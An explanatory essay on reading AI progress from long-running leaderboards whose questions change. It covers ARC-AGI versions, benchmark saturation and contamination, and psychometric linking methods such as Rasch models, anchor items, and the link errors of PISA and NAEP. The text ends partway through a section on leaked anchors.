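# Tracking AI progress with leaderboards that run for years, when the test questions keep changing

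## What a long-running leaderboard records, and why its questions change

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by their scores on a test. A longitudinal leaderboard records these scores over many rounds of testing, often for years, and people read the trend as a history of AI progress. The questions seldom last as long as the leaderboard. Models come to answer nearly all of them, the answers turn up in training data, or events settle questions whose answers were once uncertain, so the people who run the leaderboard write new ones. After that, a rise in scores can come from better models, easier questions or a more generous way of running the test.

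The ARC-AGI series is a clear example. AI researcher François Chollet devised it to test whether a system can solve kinds of visual puzzles it has not met before, and the ARC Prize Foundation maintains it. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results page. When the third version appeared in March 2026, the best verified score of any frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026); *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%.

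No model got worse in March 2026. The score went back to almost nothing because the test was new, and a single model can stand near the top of one version and near the bottom of the next. Three July 2026 entries from ARC Prize's results page:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 16 July | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.32% |
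| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |

The models' ranking changes along with their scores. GPT-5.6 was two points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the second version and 22 points behind on the third. The 22-point gap may be an underestimate, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window left time to run Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort, below the maximum.

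The meaning of the percentages has also changed. A score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is the share of puzzles solved. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no stated rules or goal, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people needed the first time they played the game.

An *item* is a single question or task in a test, such as one ARC puzzle. A *round* is one dated administration of a test, with its own items and entrants. *Ability* is the quantity testers want to estimate for a model, which is different from its raw score. *Difficulty* is how hard an item or test is for models, on the same scale as ability. People, by contrast, find the ARC puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it. The *harness* is the set of prompts, tools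 and software through which a tester runs a model, and it can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Four designs

A fixed test keeps the same items for as long as anyone uses it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was a fixed test for computer vision, and researchers tested each new image-recognition program on the same pictures as earlier ones.

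Other tests add or replace questions over time. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from programming contests and records their publication dates, so testers can limit a model's score to problems published after its training data ended. LiveBench replaces questions on a regular schedule, and forecasting leaderboards such as ForecastBench use a new set of questions about the future for each round.

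An index with numbered versions combines several tests into one score, and its publisher sometimes changes the mix of tests. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, was at version 5.0.1 when OpenAI used it in the launch charts for GPT-6.2. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through those charts.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is an ongoing contest that ranks models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The test items are whatever visitors type, and a model's rating depends on which other models are in the contest.

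ARC-AGI is somewhere between the fixed test and the numbered index. Its items stay the same within a version, and each new version is a new test.

### Saturation

The most common reason for a new test is *saturation*, when the best models score so high that their scores no longer separate them. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition, and on the results page of November 2026, ten entries from three companies stand at exactly 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly saturated. OpenAI's best score on it rose from 92.5% in July 2026 to 95.8% in November, while the company's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% to 70.3% on the standard setup. Anyone who followed only ARC-AGI-2 would have concluded that OpenAI's models had nearly stopped improving. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for the first quarter of 2027.

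In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study for ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to establish how widespread saturation is among 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and are approaching the highest level observed. If the scores are alike but not approaching that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

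Their index works from the scores of the top five models, $s_1$ down to $s_5$, and compares the spread between first and fifth with the noise one would expect from a finite number of items:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

$S$ is 1 when the five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as their spread grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". The top five scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now tied, so its index would be 1, although the study still counted ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had not saturated.

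Akhtar and colleagues set $n_{\text{eff}}$ to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. The usual formula for the noise in a percentage would use $n$ itself, and the choice has a large effect. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 91%, using $\sqrt{n} = 20$ gives a noise term of about 0.080, twice the spread between the scores, and $S$ is 0.78, which is high saturation. Using $n = 400$ gives a noise term of 0.018, less than half the spread, and $S$ drops to 0.007, in the lowest of the study's five bins. When the researchers switched to $n$ in a sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one and the rank order barely changed (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking of benchmarks by saturation therefore depends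 less on this choice than any count of saturated benchmarks does.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or above. The formula has no term for closeness to a ceiling, so five models tied at 20% would also get an index of 1, and some of the 29 may be stagnated in the study's own sense. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two). This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two steadiest predictors in a regression with all the factors together. The other was the number of items. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index when $n$ is larger.

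Many benchmark makers keep their items private in the hope that the test will last longer, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 52 public benchmarks and the 8 private ones. With only eight private benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit. The result is still plausible, because hiding the answers doesn't stop models from becoming good at what a test covers, or developers from spending years training for its familiar format, and either can lead models to bunch at the top.

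### Contamination, expiry and errors

Secrecy serves a different purpose, which is to prevent *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well because it was trained on the answers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of the standard test datasets on Kaggle, the competition platform where they worked. Information about a test can also leak without anyone publishing the items. In a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the dataset, with summary statistics and a graph, and used it to their advantage.

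Their strict rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked from the moment someone shares it online or sends it "over the wire". Few leaderboards could meet that standard. ARC Prize reports its top scores only on item sets that it does not publish, but to test a commercial model it has to send the puzzles to servers that the model's owner controls. For this it uses a set that it aptly calls Semi-Private.

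Some test questions expire even if nobody leaks them. A forecasting question closes when the event happens or fails to happen, and any model trained after that date may have news reports of the answer in its training data.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Of the 60 that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 40 had documented problems, a broad category that includes contamination as well as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous questions. They cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working repairs. Such faults keep the best possible score below 100%, and when a maintainer corrects them, every model's score can change at once.

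If a maintainer never changes a test, researchers can directly compare this year's model with earlier ones on the same questions. Sculley and colleagues credit this kind of comparison with much of the progress in computer vision. They also report that years of reuse did less harm there than one might expect. When other researchers collected new test pictures for ImageNet, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the old ones. Language models are a harder case because their makers train them on so much of the internet. A fixed public test would still give every model the same questions, but the scores would depend more and more on which questions had leaked into the training data. Once the best models reached the top score, researchers could no longer use the test to tell them apart.

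Given that choice, Sculley and colleagues would replace the fixed test with repeatable procedures, using competitions as a steady supply of new tasks. Kaggle runs such competitions, so their employer had a stake in the answer. Their approach seems right for ranking the entrants in one round, since they all face the same unfamiliar items. It is less suited to tracking progress over several years, because a procedure that produces new items every year doesn't ensure that they are as hard as the previous year's.

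### What many rounds add

A record of many rounds is still worth having because it holds information that no single test can supply, including when scores changed and how fast. The score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still below 1% in an analysis ARC Prize published on 1 May. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness at the start of September. Tests in March and September alone would have shown the same total gain of 62 points, but not that about 55 of those points came in the last eight weeks.

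The record also shows the order of events and how long one group of systems trails another. The annual ARC Prize competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. In 2025 the winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, when the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%. In early December *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 87.22% for a system built on an open model running on four modest graphics processors, and Faisal gives the winning entry's score as 91.25%. The small systems were perhaps half a year behind the large ones. This estimate is rough because the competition entries and the commercial models are tested on different sets of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

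Finally, a dated record lets people check their earlier expectations. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the benchmark's games and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. Its staff expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the models solved. In September, GPT-6 Astra, with the more generous of the two harnesses, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now says that its old expectation holds only for brute-force approaches, and that a frontier model that has worked out a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

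## Why a change in score cannot by itself be read as a change in ability

Exam boards faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they write new questions every year. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, describes a 40-question test on which the average score rises from 27 one year to 30 in another, with a different set of questions. The later students may know more, the later questions may be easier, or both may be true. No one can tell which from the two averages alone, and the same applies to scores on a leaderboard that replaces its questions.

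### Two rounds with nothing in common

The simplest formal version of the problem uses a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed in the 1950s for comparing reading tests. In the Rasch model, the probability $p$ of a correct answer depends only on the test taker's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $\delta$. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, start from it in their work on human forecasters:

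$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \delta$$

The *logit* is the logarithm of the odds of success. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one logit above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one logit below.

Suppose all the items in a round are equally hard. In round 1, the best model has ability 1.0 and the items have difficulty 0, so it scores 73%. By round 2, the testers have written harder items, with difficulty 1.0, and the best model is a new one with ability 1.5. Its ability is only 0.5 above the items' difficulty, so it scores 62%. The top score has dropped by 11 points even though the best model has improved.

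Someone reading the leaderboard sees only the 73% and the 62%. Many histories fit those two numbers equally well:

| Difficulty of round 2 items | Ability of round 2's best model | Score | Change in best ability since round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 62% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 62% | +0.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 62% | +1.5 |

Most people would assume the first row, but the third is the true one. Adding any constant $c$ to every ability and every difficulty in round 2 leaves every expected score the same, because $(\theta + c) - (\delta + c) = \theta - \delta$.

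The zero point of the scale is arbitrary in any Rasch analysis, even of a single test. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) fixes it by setting the average item difficulty to zero. Within one round this is harmless, just as it doesn't matter whether a map measures height from sea level or from the town square. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) notes that the choice of reference point becomes crucial when comparing separate groups. Setting the average difficulty to zero in both rounds assumes that the two sets of items are equally hard, as does drawing a line through the raw scores.

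More data of the same kind won't determine $c$. A million items in round 2 would only give a very precise estimate of the gap between ability and difficulty. Fifty more new models would show how far apart the new models are in ability, but a change in $c$ would still shift all their estimated abilities by the same amount.

Developers sometimes have to warn readers not to treat a change in score as a change in ability. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's system card page for GPT-5 distinguishes older standard evaluations from newer, harder ones, and readers should not take lower scores on the harder ones as simple regression.

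Testing conditions also affect scores. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) writes a benchmark score as a function of the model, the test version, the prompts or agent software, the computing budget and the scoring procedure. If the testers in the example had also switched in round 2 to a harness that gave models more help, the 62% would include its effect along with the other two. *Subset connectedness* (Winsteps), from the manual for the Rasch analysis program Facets, describes a similar problem. If an analyst enters one term for a student and another for the student's sex, the program cannot determine how to divide "ability" between them. The same problem arises when testers have run a model with only one harness.

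### What one old model settles

Now suppose the testers run the best model from round 1 on the round 2 items, in the same way as before, and it scores 50%. That score has a logit of 0, so the items' difficulty must equal the model's ability, which was 1.0. The new model's ability is 0.5 logits higher, at 1.5. The old model's score rules out the other rows of the table, because the model would have scored 73% again if the round 2 items had been no harder than the old ones, and 27% if their difficulty had been 2.0.

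The new model would have scored 82% on the round 1 items, nine points more than the old model, and it leads by twelve points on the round 2 items. Both gaps correspond to the same difference in ability, 0.5 logits.

A single old model is enough here because the Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Some methods, such as the one in *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026), also estimate this sharpness for each test. Stretching the whole ability scale then changes none of the predictions, provided that the tests' parameters are adjusted to match. To join two rounds with such a method, testers would need at least two old models of different ability, since they have to determine a stretch as well as a shift.

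### When a set of results is connected

The old model is one example of a *link*, meaning anything that connects two rounds so that their scores can go on one scale. An analyst can check whether a set of results has enough links by drawing a dot for every model and every item, and a line wherever a model attempted an item. Two models can go on the same scale only if a path of lines connects them. Without a path, the analyst has to fill in the missing information with an assumption.

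Linacre's *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (2013) gives about the smallest possible example of this problem. Persons A and B take items 1 and 2, while persons C and D take items 3 and 4. Each person gets one item right. Their equal scores suggest equal ability, but if items 3 and 4 are harder, C and D are more able than A and B. We can't tell from these scores which pair of items is harder, because no one took items from both pairs.

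Economists have the same problem when they divide wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. Workers who change employers link firms into a network. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (He and Robin, 2026) gives the general rule that each separate piece of the network needs its own arbitrary zero point. Two leaderboard rounds that share no items or models therefore have separate zero points, and $c$ is the unknown distance between them.

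Two tests with no questions in common can still be linked through a chain of overlapping tests. Wright (1993), in *Equitable Test Equating*, describes 36 mathematics tests for American pupils from first to eighth grade, with 3,000 questions in total. The tests got harder step by step and overlapped in some of their questions, so researchers could put 12,000 pupils on one scale, including first-graders and eighth-graders who had no questions in common. A leaderboard can link its first round to its tenth through the rounds between, although each link adds some error. Estimates are very imprecise when only a few connections hold the network together, as He and Robin also warn.

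A line between two dots also carries little information if the result was certain in advance. If the old model had failed every item in round 2, the Rasch estimate of the gap would have been infinite, and the testers would have known only that the new items were much too hard for it. Linacre describes a less obvious case from an Olympic skating competition. The judges' ratings put five performances above the other 75, but without occasional reversals, the ratings couldn't show how far above. Linacre took ten years to notice this, although people had analysed the data many times.

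Old models are useful for linking two versions of a test only if they get some of the new items right and some wrong. Frontier models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, so re-running the models of 2025 would have shown little beyond the fact that it was far harder than ARC-AGI-2.

### Four kinds of link, and what each assumes

Testers can repeat some items, called *anchor items*, from one round to the next, but they then have to assume that these items are still as hard for a model of the same ability. In Kolen's worked example, two 100-item tests have 20 items in common. Group A averages 72 on the first test and 65% on the common items, while group B averages 77 on the second test and 75% on the common items. Group B does ten percentage points better on the common items but only five points better overall, so the second test looks about five points harder. Kolen calls this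 analysis a considerable oversimplification and says that a full method might even reverse the answer.

The common items also have to resemble the whole test. Kolen imagines one group that gets 70% on one type of item and 80% on another, and a second group with these figures reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both types, the groups tie at 75%. If three quarters of the common items are of the first type, the second group appears to be ahead because it scores 77.5% on those items and the first group scores 72.5%. Even a well-chosen set of common items adds some uncertainty, known as link error, because a different set would have given a slightly different answer.

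Contamination is the greater danger for AI models, since an anchor item becomes easier for any model that has trained on it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified for this reason. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* states that improvements on the test increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. An analyst who used the test's items as anchors would credit new models with ability they don't have.

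Re-running old models, as in the two-round example, avoids that trap as long as the new items are unfamiliar to old and new models alike. The re-run models, called *anchor models*, must be the same models as before, run in the same harness. Exam boards can seldom re-use test-takers this way, because students who sit two tests get tired during the second or learn from the first. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models do neither, so a whole population of them can attempt every item. But commercial models can change after release. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, the GPT-5 system card page cautions that results from live models may differ from those at launch.

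A leaderboard does not need items or models shared between rounds if its testers draw every round's items at random from one large pool, because average difficulty then differs between rounds only by chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) bases a set of statistical methods on the idea that a test's questions are a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. He notes that analysts can then compare two models even if testers gave them different random subsets.

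Reading a change in score as a change in ability assumes that the pool of questions never changes. That is reasonable for a large private bank of finished questions, but much less reasonable for questions about current events. Merkle and colleagues note that new geopolitical questions must be written by hand, with no guarantee that they are as good as the old ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts its scores for the estimated difficulty of each question.

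Exam boards usually randomise who takes which version of a test. They alternate two versions along the rows of an exam hall, so that the groups taking them are about equally able, and attribute any difference in average score to the questions. A leaderboard can do this with models available at the same time, but not across years, because treating the models of 2025 and 2026 as random draws from the same population would mean assuming that there had been no progress.

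The remaining option is to measure difficulty outside the leaderboard, for example by the share of people who solve an item, the time an expert needs for it, or the judgement of specialists. This works only if whatever makes items hard by the outside measure also makes them hard for models, and to the same degree in each round. ARC-AGI-2 shows that this cannot be assumed, since people found its items easy long before models did.

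All four kinds of link also depend on the two rounds testing the same thing. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists the requirements for exam boards to treat scores from two tests as interchangeable. The tests must measure the same quantity under the same conditions and with equally high reliability, and the conversion between their scores must be the same whichever group of test takers is used to calculate it. Moses describes these as ideals that testers are unlikely to meet perfectly.

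The July 2026 ARC-AGI scores tabulated earlier can be used to test the last condition. If we loosely treat them as success rates, the third version is 5.0 logits harder than the second based on GPT-5.6's scores, but only 3.1 logits harder based on Claude Opus 5's. Testers had run both models on both versions, so the network was connected, but no single difference in difficulty fits both models' scores because the two versions test partly different abilities. Kolen makes the same distinction for exams, where equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content.

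### When the mix of items changes

Real rounds mix easy and hard items, and a change in the proportions can move the average even when performance on each type of item stays the same. Suppose a model gets 90% of a leaderboard's easy items right and 40% of its hard ones. It scores 65% if half the items are easy, but 50% if only a fifth are.

The shift can even hide an improvement. Suppose a newer model beats the old one on both kinds of item, getting 94% of the easy ones and 46% of the hard ones. If a fifth of the items are easy, it scores 55.6%, which is 9.4 points below the old model's 65% in the earlier round. We can split this change into two parts, using averages of the two rounds as weights. The different mix of items accounts for −14.7 points and better performance for +5.3. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of how researchers design benchmarks, uses a similar split on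 its own data. It attributes 7.91 points of a 7.96-point rise in one trend to changes within groups of papers, and 0.05 to a change in the mix of groups.

A leaderboard's publisher can do the same calculation if it records every item's type and publishes scores by type. This is worth doing whenever the types change between rounds, as they did in Metaculus's forecasting tournaments. But it solves only part of the problem, because it treats a hard item in round 2 as equivalent to a hard item in round 1. A change in score within a type could still come from a change in the items rather than in ability.

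Even if the average difficulty stays constant, a model's score can change without a change in its ability. If every item in one round has difficulty 0, and another round has half its items at difficulty −2 and half at +2, a model with ability 0 scores 50% on both. A model with ability 1.0 scores 73% on the first but 61% on the second, where it gets 95% of the easy half and 27% of the hard half. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore treats a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties and compares benchmarks by how far their distributions differ.

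### Sampling error

Even with a perfectly stable pool of items, scores would vary from round to round because each round contains only some of the possible items. The standard error of a percentage score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. For a model that scores 70% on 100 items, this is 4.6 percentage points. To compare two such scores from separate rounds, one has to combine the two errors:

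$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{4.6^2 + 4.6^2} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so two rounds of 100 items cannot reliably detect a change smaller than about 13 points. Reducing the margin to five points would require about 650 items in each round.

The formula assumes that items are independent, which they often are not. Some tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test of this kind. Published standard errors are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that those from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

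Shared items reduce the error of a comparison. When two models answer different questions, one of them may simply have drawn an easier set. When they answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and most of the luck cancels out in the difference. Miller gives the formula, in which $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results item by item:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

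If $r$ is 0.5, the error in the example drops from 6.5 points to 4.6. The drop is larger when the two models tend to get the same items right and the same items wrong. If $r$ were zero, sharing items would not make the comparison more precise.

Some of the remaining error comes from the models themselves, which may answer the same question differently on each attempt. Testers can reduce this error by asking each question many times and averaging the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using typical pairs of models that get about half of them right. When the two models answer different questions, once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 6 points. It falls to 4 when they answer the same questions, and to between 1 and 2 when their repeated answers are also averaged.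 Together, the two changes reduce the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

These errors also affect links. In the two-round example, the new model scored 62% and the old one 50% on the round 2 items. If there were 100 items and the testers published only the two percentages, the 95% margin on that 12-point gap would be about 14 points, so the models could be equally good. If the testers also published the results for each item, and the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be just under 10 points, and the same re-run would show that the new model was better.

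## Repeating questions from one round to the next

Exam boards usually give two groups of students some of the same questions, called anchor items, when they can't assume that the groups are equally able. As Moses describes, these questions may be part of both tests or sit in a separate section.

With the Rasch model the calculation is short. The analyst estimates the difficulty of every item in round 1, then does the same for round 2 from scratch, setting the average difficulty of the new items to zero. Each anchor now has two estimated difficulties, on scales with different zero points. The difference between them is an estimate of $c$, the unknown distance between the two zero points:

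$$d_i = \hat\delta_{i,1} - \hat\delta_{i,2}$$

The analyst averages $d_i$ over the anchors and adds the result to every ability and difficulty from round 2. In the earlier two-round example, the new items were 1.0 logit harder than the old ones and the new model was 0.5 logits above them. Suppose the testers had also repeated six items:

| Anchor | Difficulty in round 1 | Difficulty in round 2 | Shift |
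|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.9 | 0.9 |
| B | −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| F | 0.5 | −1.7 | 2.2 |

The first five anchors have an average shift of 1.0, which puts the new model at 1.5, its true ability. Item F has become 1.2 logits easier relative to the other five. If the analyst keeps it, the average shift rises to 1.2 and the new model appears to be at 1.7.

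Analysts therefore look for anchors whose difficulty has changed relative to the rest, and drop them if they can find a reason for the change. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, repeats an example from the psychometrician Rebecca Zwick. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know, used an identically worded science question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had got better at science, so it no longer measured quite the same thing.

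### How precise the link is

Analysts can estimate the size of the link error from the anchors themselves. Its standard error is the spread of the shifts divided by the square root of the number of anchors, $L$:

$$SE_{\text{link}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{L}}, \qquad s_d = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{L-1}}$$

For anchors A to E this is 0.06 logits, and with F included it is 0.21.

Testing more people, or more models, removes only part of this error. Some of the spread arises because too few test takers attempted each item to estimate its difficulty precisely, and that part shrinks as more take the test. But even if an analyst had a million test takers and knew each anchor's shift almost exactly, the shifts would still differ, because items also become easier or harder relative to one another, as the acid rain question did.

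Suppose the real shifts vary between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and about half the test takers get each anchor right. The standard error of the link is then roughly:

| Test takers per round | 20 anchors | 80 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Once there are a few hundred test takers, only adding more anchor questions helps. A leaderboard with 20 models is far below that number, so adding either models or anchor questions would help.

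School surveys repeat many questions for this reason. TIMSS and PIRLS, two international surveys of pupils, carry 60% of their items over to the next round, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*. The 2007 and 2011 rounds of TIMSS shared 126 eighth-grade mathematics items.

### The published link errors of PISA

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, publishes its link errors, so readers can see how much these errors matter. The *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) describes the procedure above. Analysts estimated item difficulties from the answers of 31,500 students, 500 from each of 63 countries, and shifted the scale so that the common items had the same average difficulty as in 2009.

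PISA's formula for the link error refines the one above in two ways. It counts units instead of single questions, because questions often come in units that share a text or a diagram, and the difficulties of questions in one unit may move together. It also gives more weight to units worth more marks. If every unit had one question worth one mark, the two formulas would be the same.

Norway's average in mathematics rose from 495 in 2003 to 498 in 2009, on a scale where the standard deviation across OECD students was originally 100. The standard errors of the two averages were 2.38 and 2.40, and the link error was 1.99:

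$$\sqrt{2.38^2 + 2.40^2 + 1.99^2} = 3.92$$

A three-point rise is well within the noise. Without the link error, the total error would have been 3.38. But even if Norway had tested all its 15-year-olds, the link error alone would have left a 95% margin of about four points on the change.

Four points is a large change for a PISA average. The OECD reports that, up to 2018, its members' average in mathematics had never changed by more than that from one assessment to the next. This average has a much smaller sampling error than Norway's, so the choice of common items was a large part of the uncertainty about whether the average had changed at all. It then fell by much more, almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022 and, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, another 9 between 2022 and 2025.

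Link errors also build up over time. In the technical report's worked examples, the mathematics link error is 1.35 points from 2003 to 2006, 1.33 from 2006 to 2009, and 1.99 from 2003 to 2009. If the first two errors were independent, they would combine to 1.90.

Every country's score goes through the same conversion, so the error is the same for all of them. If it adds two points to Norway's score, it also adds two to Japan's, so it doesn't affect the gap between them or any change in that gap since the previous round. On a leaderboard, a poor link could likewise make all the new models look too strong without affecting their order or the estimate of how far one company had gained on another.

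PISA changed how it calculates link error in 2015. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), analysts now score an earlier round twice, once with its original item difficulties and once with difficulties re-estimated from later data. They align the two sets of results so that the differences average zero, then take the spread of the differences across countries as the link error. The alignment seems to remove what the old formula measured, a shift shared by every country. Robitzsch and Lüdtke examine the newer measure in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*. Link errors from the old and new methods should not be treated as one series.

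### The reading scores of 1986

Both the check for odd anchors and the link error depend on differences in how the anchors shift. Neither reveals a shift that all the anchors share, as happened to NAEP in 1986.

*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported a large fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds in just two years, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Reading ability across a whole country doesn't normally change that fast. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that this was apparently the first such result in the survey's 18 years, and that officials had delayed publication by at least four months to investigate.

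The pupils in 1986 had answered questions from the 1984 test, but in different booklets. The reading questions shared booklets with writing tasks in 1984, and with other subjects such as mathematics and science in 1986. The order of the questions and the time allowed for them had also changed. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that a panel of experts blamed the changes in design and administration. Most of the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker readers in particular. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real.

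The 1986 data couldn't settle the argument because every pupil in the new sample had used the new booklets. So in 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 version of the test to one random sample of pupils and the 1986 version to another. Any difference in scores beyond chance had to come from the booklets and the way NAEP had administered them. The analysts could then correct the 1986 results for that difference.

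*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the results. According to the summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), most of the fall probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. Chall was partly right, because average reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, even among the 13-year-olds, who had first appeared to improve. By 1988 it was back at its 1984 level. The investigators still did not fully understand the results, and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend.

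Their report ended with a rule that people usually credit to Albert Beaton, one of its authors: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP followed this rule by splitting into two assessments. The main assessment could change with the school curriculum, while the long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures.

The harness is an AI leaderboard's equivalent of a booklet. If testers repeat 50 items but allow models more time, a larger budget or better tools, all 50 may become easier at once, and the link between rounds will still look excellent. The 1988 experiment is much easier to repeat with models than with pupils, because the same model can take the test under both sets of conditions.

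### When the anchors leak

Leaked anchors cause the same problem. If the anchors' answers enter the training data of every new model between the two rounds, and this makes each anchor 0.3 logits easier for those models, a new model that would have answered half the anchors correctly will answer 57% correctly.

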